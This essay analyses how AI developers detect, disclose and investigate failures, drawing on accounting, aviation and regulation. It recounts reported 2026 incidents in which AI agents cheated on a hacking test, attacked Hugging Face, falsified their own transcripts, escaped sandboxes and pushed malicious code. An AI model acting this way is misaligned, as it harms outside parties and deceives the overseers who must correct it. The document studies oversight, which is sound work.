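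The candid companies fared worse after a correction. They were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit and 15 to 26% more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year. They were also 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors and about 6% more likely to face action by the financial regulator, though the evidence for this last difference was weaker. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the error's size and duration and investors' reaction, and it also held among companies that seemed to have misreported on purpose.

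Rice and colleagues suggest that an earlier admission makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know. Something similar has already happened to OpenAI. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a letter that state attorneys general sent the company on August 3, citing reports that internal "red flags" had preceded the attack on Hugging Face. A developer's lawyers might conclude that its staff should write down as little as possible about odd behaviour in tests.

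The accounting study includes only companies that eventually had to correct their accounts, so it does not show that candour is a mistake overall. It leaves out any company that admitted a weakness, repaired its controls and never published a false figure, and such a company may have avoided a great deal of trouble. The study shows what happens when a company admits a weakness and later has to correct its accounts anyway. Managers may still fear that outcome more than they value the benefits of an early repair.

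Rice and Weber (2012) found in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* that the share of companies admitting existing weaknesses in their internal controls had fallen over time. Companies that needed more outside capital were also less likely to admit them. If the same is true of AI developers, which raise large sums to pay for computing power, those that most need outside capital will be the least candid.

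### Quick confessions and confidential reports

Punishment can also spoil the reports people do make. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) followed an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees, 400 of them operators doing safety-critical work. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder or more training. About six months into the two-year study, the organisation let operators report in confidence to a safety team of fellow operators.

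The number and quality of reports both rose. Under the old system, operators had readily confessed to errors rather than simply staying quiet out of fear, because a quick confession satisfied the manager and ended the questions. One admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said the manager had encouraged this by assuming a single, wrong cause. In interviews, operators said they reported more mainly because they had a chance to make a difference, and less because they wouldn't be punished. This was one organisation with no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

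The researchers call a story that ends with somebody's error a "first story", and one that explains why the error made sense at the time a "second story". "The model went rogue" is a first story. It blames the model, so retraining the model seems to solve the problem. "Our contractor and we misunderstood each other" can also be a first story. Much of OpenAI's August report was a second story, since it explained what had encouraged the agents to cheat and why staff had missed the early signs. The report was also far more useful to other developers than the July announcement.

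Fear of a supervisor may even affect what people learn in private. Experiments with novice pilots in flight simulators, together with an analysis of real pilots' reports of dangerous incidents, found that pilots learn from a close call when they think about what they could have done differently. Pilots who were accountable to supervisors in their organisation were less likely to think this way, and may have been preparing a defence instead.

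Aviation addresses this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which received about 30,000 reports a year in the early 2000s. NASA runs it, so pilots' reports don't go to their employers or to the regulator that could punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration also generally waives the fine or licence suspension if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days. It can still record the violation, and the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

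Similar rules for AI would not have protected OpenAI from the consequences of the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider. They might have covered an engineer who noticed the message board in May and reported it to an independent body. Protection would be more useful at that stage, because the attack was still six weeks away. The public would also give up little, since nobody outside the company had yet suffered harm they could sue over.

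### Reporting duties and the European investigations

Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosures, which gives companies less choice about whether to report a failure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The state may withhold these reports from the public, which reduces the damage that filing one could do to a company's reputation.

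The act defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face meets that description. Regulators could define incidents in a way that excludes such cases, as air traffic controllers did with the near miss over La Guardia.

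The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. As in California, the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that never reviews its old test runs can leave an incident unreported for years without missing a deadline.

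In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their summer incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In a second round of requests, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had answered by late November, according to 黃's *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

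It is unclear whether the act applies, because it exempts research and testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption plainly covers these incidents. An unnamed Commission official replied that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk.

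An investigation would not necessarily punish disclosure. The Commission has good reason to ask why two companies let their models attack outsiders, and it would be absurd for disclosure to end all inquiry. But the two cases may affect other developers differently. OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face might have come out anyway, but Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about its incidents. If Anthropic is heavily fined after disclosing them, another developer with 100,000 old transcripts has a reason not to read them.

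A simple calculation shows how large the difference in penalties would have to be. Suppose a company pays a fine F if it reports an incident, and a larger fine kF if it hides the incident and someone finds out, which happens with probability r. Considering fines alone, reporting is cheaper only if

r × k > 1

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the fine for hiding an incident must be more than ten times the fine for a reported one to make hiding more expensive on average. The AI Act caps fines for these developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a large company faced the full 3% for hiding an incident, the fine for a reported one would have to be below 0.3% of turnover.

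Even that would not deter a company that never looked for failures, because it would have hidden nothing. To deter it, regulators would have to require developers to monitor their tests and search their records, and penalise those that did not, whether or not an incident came to light.

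## What has to happen after a failure for oversight to count as working?

Laws can push companies to look for failures and report them, but a report makes people safer only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff learned of the agents' message board in May 2026 and again in June, and the agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. To judge whether oversight worked, an outsider has to ask what the company did after finding the problem and whether it had already committed to doing that.

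### Promises made before the result

Many large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will respond to particular test results. METR's list of these frameworks includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI committed to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

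A company that makes such a promise has less freedom to explain away a bad result. After a failure, staff can usually find reasons, some of them good, why the test was unfair or the threshold too strict. But if the company can choose the threshold after seeing the score, it can count any score as a pass.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that dangerous models score above the company's threshold 80% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If the company never moves the threshold, a report that the model scored below it lowers the probability of danger to about 5%. If the company responds to half of all failing scores by raising the threshold enough for the model to pass, the same report lowers the probability only to about 14%. If it always does so, every model passes and the report leaves the probability at 20%.

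Moving the threshold after a failure does less damage if the company publishes both the score and the old threshold, because readers can then compare the two. The move still counts against the claim that oversight worked, because the company accepted a result it had called unacceptable.

Some changes to a threshold are reasonable, since the people who set it may never have seen a model close to it. A change is easier to trust if an outsider approved it, or if it applies only to later models, not the one that just failed. California's transparency act requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their framework. This makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards, but does not prevent it from doing so.

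The wording of the promise matters too, because a company that has to act only when a test proves a model dangerous can avoid acting by testing badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted when they could not rule out a dangerous ability, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. By 1986 NASA had drifted to the opposite rule, and engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

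### The frameworks in late 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Rules that old may well need revision, but the timing was awkward because OpenAI had just found that an upcoming model might have crossed one of those thresholds. A 2025 revision had already allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

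Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now publishes regular risk reports, and outsiders review parts of them.

One such review shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle this. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other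 developers.

The firmest promises in these frameworks concern abilities, such as hacking, more than tendencies, such as cheating. Anthropic's choice of a final version of Claude Mythos 5 shows what can happen without a firm promise. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, only one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded it for stopping when something legitimately prevented it from finishing a task. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

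Anthropic now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. It had seen a faint sign of the problem in its tests and weighed that sign against convenience. The company says it won't accept such a compromise in more powerful models. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if Anthropic quantified it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the cost of a response

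Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for internal use. In Apollo's tests the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and sometimes tried to forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic attributed this largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and reduced that readiness through further training.

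Anthropic did not release the early version, but this is fairly weak evidence of good oversight. Developers normally keep training an early version anyway, so following the advice probably required little sacrifice, and a careless company might have done the same.

The stricter safeguards on the final model are better evidence. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. Under its policy at the time, it added filters for such requests and strengthened protection against theft of the model. These measures cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions, so a company that did not take its own policy seriously would have been tempted to skip them.

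However, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for the safeguards about a week before announcing them. The new version no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model. Anthropic may have had a sensible reason, since such employees are very hard to stop. But it made the change just before the standard took effect, so its claim to have met the standard is less impressive than it would have been under the old version.

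### What OpenAI changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage and barred its researchers from using it. For about two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

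The attack was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also tested Astra, an upcoming model that took no part in the attack, and could not rule out that its hacking ability was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made them more urgent.

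The slowdown is therefore some evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises about dangerous abilities, and weaker evidence about how it responds when its agents misbehave. By mid-November it had released a flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether OpenAI kept its August promise with that release depends on how well the safeguards worked and whether the rewritten framework's safeguard requirements were as strict as the old one's.

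Some of OpenAI's steps were expensive. Its new monitoring may use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to do their work, according to TechSpot. A company interested only in appearances would probably choose something cheaper. The pause is harder to assess because OpenAI had not said when the slowdown began or when it would end, according to TechSpot. OpenAI lost no sales by withdrawing the research model, which it had never meant to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, stayed on the market. The version on sale had the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

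### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a monitor that watches each test as it runs. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

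Outside testers who use unreleased models with weaker safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Before every test, they should check that the sandbox is closed and that the model can solve the task, because models given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not the model has a connection. The prompts in the spring and summer tests had instead told Claude that it had no internet access. Because this was false, Claude had a reason to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

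Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. It had already frozen all changes to these environments for about a month in April, after staff began producing them faster than they could check them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. But it also found that some faulty environments had stayed in training too long even though automated monitors had caught them, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

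### Curing the cause or hiding the symptom

Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the same model might do harm the next time it had internet access. In early July, OpenAI made the mistake of fixing its software but not its agents' tendency to cheat. Retraining a model can also leave the cause of the failure in place.

Suppose the company in the invented case of the faked checks retrains its model and repeats the test, and the model fakes its checks in none of 100 runs. If its true rate were still 12%, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 300,000, so the training almost certainly changed something. But the model would also score zero if it had only learned to recognise this test. Other tests are better at distinguishing a model that has learned this from one that has stopped faking checks.

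| Check after retraining | If the training removed the cause | If it removed only the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The original test | The model passes | The model passes |
| A test with a different setting and the same temptation | The model passes | The model often fails |
| Monitoring of ordinary use | Faked checks are rare | Faked checks continue |

Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to a model's training or removing it. Anthropic suspected that its models misbehaved partly because some training environments had rewarded cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placed the model in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models without that training never did.

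The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, because Anthropic used a far higher share of bad environments than normal training contains. Anthropic found no single root cause for the incidents.

In another experiment, a half-trained version of Mythos 5 received a wider range of alignment exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-trained version, scored about 4.1. The scenarios were separate from the training, so this is stronger evidence of a real improvement than better results on the exercises would have been.

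Anthropic's later models also did better when Anthropic recreated the incidents. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when it said that its surroundings were fake, which was true in the simulation. The result doesn't show how it would behave if it mistook a real company for a fake one.

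A similar disagreement arose over AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI (2026) investigated the causes, and Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If training is the reason, Anthropic has at least partly fixed the cause, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the danger may be as great as before and harder to see.

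### What METR asked for

If a company investigates its own failure, outsiders have to trust its account of the cause and the fix. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out what the agents did and why, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training were responsible. METR also wanted investigators to judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

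In May, METR (2026) had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR drew the incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. Its report covered the risks from agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

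The list makes it hard to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as a freak event, but it can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed honestly.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to an outside investigation by two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days on its premises.

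The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Wijk and colleagues had to find out which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, whether the hacking test itself had contributed.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers, as is commonly reported. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained dishonestly.

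The agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack's main phase soon joined in.

The agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Every case the investigators found was a small test of the technique, and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer rather than people. The finding is still serious for oversight, because the same technique could deceive a human investigator or a monitor that reads transcripts. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

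### Was the inquiry too narrow?

The access that OpenAI gave fell well short of what METR had proposed the day before they reached their agreement.

| What METR wanted investigators to do | What they could do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could not run the research model, which supplied about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | They had about 1,300, most with small gaps |
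| Interview staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | This was outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the remedies would work | This was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, but Wijk and colleagues were allowed to say so, and they reported no other important redactions.

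Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that the investigators had left out the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, which was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. Some said the inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same investigators again.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence. They used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

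The main reply to the critics is that the public learned far more than it would have from OpenAI alone. The return visits support this. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and substantially revised their report. They could then check the transcripts against the message board, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

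Both sides are largely right, because they are judging different things. The inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had corrected the cause, which the investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI had also put the research model out of reach by encrypting it. That prevents the model from failing again, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's other models have the same fault. Because OpenAI did not destroy the model, a later investigation could still examine it.

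Outsiders have since tested one of the remedies, OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat it and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the test, but the monitoring will improve only if the company fixes those vulnerabilities.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

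Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR could look at transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended.

The inquiry was useful before it began, because gathering transcripts for METR in August led Anthropic to a set that its July search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up. A software fault kept it from stopping, and it went on to break into a real organisation's system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

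METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Readers could mistake its other published work on Anthropic for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, though it made no redactions. For now, the terms of access show that Anthropic is willing to let outsiders look, but not what METR found.

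### A crash investigator for AI

At both companies, outsiders can investigate only if the company invites them. An alternative is a federal investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" on this model in 2016, and critics of the OpenAI inquiry made the same comparison.

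The NTSB can demand evidence and decides for itself what to investigate and publish. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts but do not write the conclusions. The board cannot fine anyone or order changes, and people suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. These limits make it easier for companies to be candid, but they also mean a regulator can ignore the board's recommendations.

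AI incidents are in some ways easier to investigate than crashes. If a company keeps the model and its records, an investigator can rerun the moments before the failure and change one detail at a time. For this to work, companies would need a duty to preserve both, and investigations would need skilled staff, who are scarce. Commercial secrets would also need protection, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave them as a reason for redactions.

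An earlier attempt to copy the NTSB shows how fragile such a body can be. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major computer security failures. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, but in 2024 it still produced a tough report on a break-in at Microsoft, which it found the company could have prevented. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. To do better, an investigator for AI would need the legal power to compel evidence and some protection from dismissal.

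Congress has at least begun to take evidence. METR's president spoke about the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at a Senate hearing in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Auditors before standards

The White House has chosen a lighter arrangement for now. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

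An auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, usually on a regular schedule, while an accident investigator asks why something went wrong, including whether the rules were any good. A competent auditor might have noticed in June that OpenAI was not using its reasoning monitors on hacking tests, but only if some rule had required the company to use them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make precise, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could truthfully certify such a score without learning whether the model was safe.

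Outside testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest, since it hopes to supply these evaluators, but the dates support its argument. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI in late May could have asked why agents were leaving one another messages, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. To make a difference, the evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the tests, or direct access to someone who had it.

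## How should an outside observer update on a reported failure?

Most people lack the access of an evaluator inside an AI company and have to judge a failure from a system card, a company's statement or a news story. They can still reach a reasonable estimate if they first decide which claim they are updating their belief about, and then ask how the failure came to light.

### Which claim is changing?

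A failed evaluation can change a reader's beliefs about the model as the company tested it, the model as customers use it, the company's oversight, or the models the company will build next. It may be strong evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another.

A failure usually reveals most about the model as tested, so a reader has to know how the released model differs before drawing conclusions about it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A hundredfold fall would reduce an attack rate of 10% of runs to 1 in 1,000.

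Sometimes a failure depends mostly on one feature of the setting. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated flagrantly at puzzles, and changing its instructions seldom stopped it. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that most of the cheating disappeared when the model had to play against a human. The researchers would have been more worried if the cheating had continued. A reader who cares about the released model should look for this kind of result because it helps show the limits of the danger.

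A reader who revises their view of oversight should specify whether they mean its ability to find problems, stop them or correct their cause. Their estimate of the risk from future models should depend mainly on whether the failure came from a quirk of one test or from training methods the company will use again.

### What if a victim finds the failure?

Who found the failure matters most for the claim about oversight. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a failure that the company's own testers found and published was evidence of both danger and working oversight. Suppose instead that a victim finds the failure, because the model harms someone outside the company before anyone inside notices.

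The reader starts with the same beliefs as before, a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and a 50% chance that the oversight works. The reader then estimates that a victim would be the first to find a failure in 2% of dangerous models if oversight works and 30% if it is poor, and in 1% of safe models either way. These figures are again illustrative.

| Case | Models | Failures a victim finds first | Share of those failures |
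|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, working oversight | 100 | 2 | 5% |
| Dangerous model, poor oversight | 100 | 30 | 75% |
| Safe model, working oversight | 400 | 4 | 10% |
| Safe model, poor oversight | 400 | 4 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 100% |

The probability of danger rises from 20% to 80%, and the probability of working oversight falls from 50% to 15%. The probability of the worst case, a dangerous model under poor oversight, rises from 10% to 75%, whereas it rose only to 12.5% when the company's own testers found the failure.

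Changing the assumptions one at a time again shows how much depends on them.

| Assumption changed | Danger | Working oversight | Worst case, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 10% → 75% |
| Under poor oversight, a victim is first for 10% of dangerous models, not 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% → 50% |
| Under working oversight, a victim is first for 10% of dangerous models, not 2% | 83% | 29% | 10% → 63% |
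| Under poor oversight, a victim is first for 10% of safe models, not 1% | 42% | 8% | 10% → 39% |
| The reader starts with danger at 5% | 46% | 30% | 2.5% → 43% |
| The reader starts with working oversight at 90% | 55% | 61% | 2% → 34% |

When victims are the first to notice a failure, danger becomes more likely in every row, working oversight less likely, and the worst case much more likely. The direction of these changes is robust, though the exact figure of 75% is not. The probability of working oversight would stop falling only if such oversight did nothing to keep victims from noticing first. When testers find the failure, the worst case could become more or less likely.

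The probability of danger rises least in the fourth row, where poor oversight often lets even a safe model do harm, perhaps because a mistake in the test setup gives it a real target. So before concluding that a model is probably dangerous, a reader should ask whether a more cautious model would have done the same thing in the same position.

If an outside researcher finds the failure, how it reflects on the company depends largely on whether the company invited the researcher to look. An invited tester is part of the company's oversight, so the discovery counts partly in the company's favour.

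### How long did it take, and did luck play a part?

A delay in noticing a failure counts against oversight if the harm can happen before anyone checks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, so a company that needs nine days to notice cannot prevent such an attack. Nine days might be quick enough to catch a model that slowly corrupts a research project. If the company was selling the model during the delay, the reader should also worry more about the released model, since the same fault could have affected customers.

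A planned check will run again on the next model, while a lucky discovery may never happen again and suggests that similar problems may have gone unnoticed.

A model can also look safer than it is by luck. In the most reassuring of Anthropic's summer incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the record, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. A reader who had raised their opinion of the model because it stopped should reverse most of that change.

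### Was the failure predicted, and was the response costly?

If a company predicts a failure in writing and then observes it, a reader who believed the prediction learns little new about the model. The testers deserve credit for understanding what the company had built. A failure the company did not predict makes it more likely that the model has other faults nobody has anticipated, so it should lower the reader's confidence in the oversight and in future models.

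Anthropic had partly predicted its incidents, since its earlier system cards described milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind them. In one business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices, which it had previously called unethical. But Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that the problem could be this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

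A costly response is evidence of working oversight because a company with poor oversight would be less likely to make one. Suppose that 60% of companies with working oversight would delay a profitable release after a given failure, but only 10% of those with poor oversight would. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a delay raises the probability of working oversight from 50% to 86%. If 95% of companies with working oversight and 90% of those with poor oversight would publish a statement about how seriously they take safety, the statement raises the probability from 50% to only 51%.

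An expensive response can also be evidence of danger. The company knows more about its model than outsiders do, and it would seldom give up revenue over a fault it considered trivial. A long pause may therefore be a good reason to worry more about the model that failed and less about the company's next one.

### How many failures did everyone miss?

A list of reported failures leaves out those that nobody found, but two reviewers who work separately can help to estimate their number. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems in a model and another finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer found two-thirds of all the problems, then the 20 on that list imply a total of 30:

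estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different problems, so about five remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

This estimate assumes that the problems one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose a model has 20 easy problems, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each of which either has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 18 problems, and 13 of those are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 25, but there are actually 40. The reviewers' findings overlap mostly on the easy problems, which makes the search look more complete than it was.

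If reviewers use the same tools or have read each other's notes, their findings will also overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the reviewers divide the work, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

As a second reviewer, METR (2026) noticed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed, and suspected there was more. If METR and Anthropic each published a full list of their findings, readers could estimate how much both had missed, although the estimate would probably be too low.

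### Planting faults to test the auditors

A company can also plant known faults and count how many its auditors find. If the auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find nine real faults, the likely total of real faults is 9 / 0.6, or 15, and they have missed about six.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated systems that score its answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three discovered it, but the fourth, which could send the model questions but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

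Three of the four teams succeeded, which suggests a catch rate of 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The team that failed had the access most like an ordinary outsider's. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to an automated auditor. It succeeded in 13% of single attempts, and 42% of the time when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts.

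*AuditBench* (2026) extended the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on written documents were easier to expose than those trained on demonstrations. A catch rate measured on planted faults may therefore be wrong for faults that arise by accident. If accidental faults are harder to spot, auditors will again underestimate how many they have missed.

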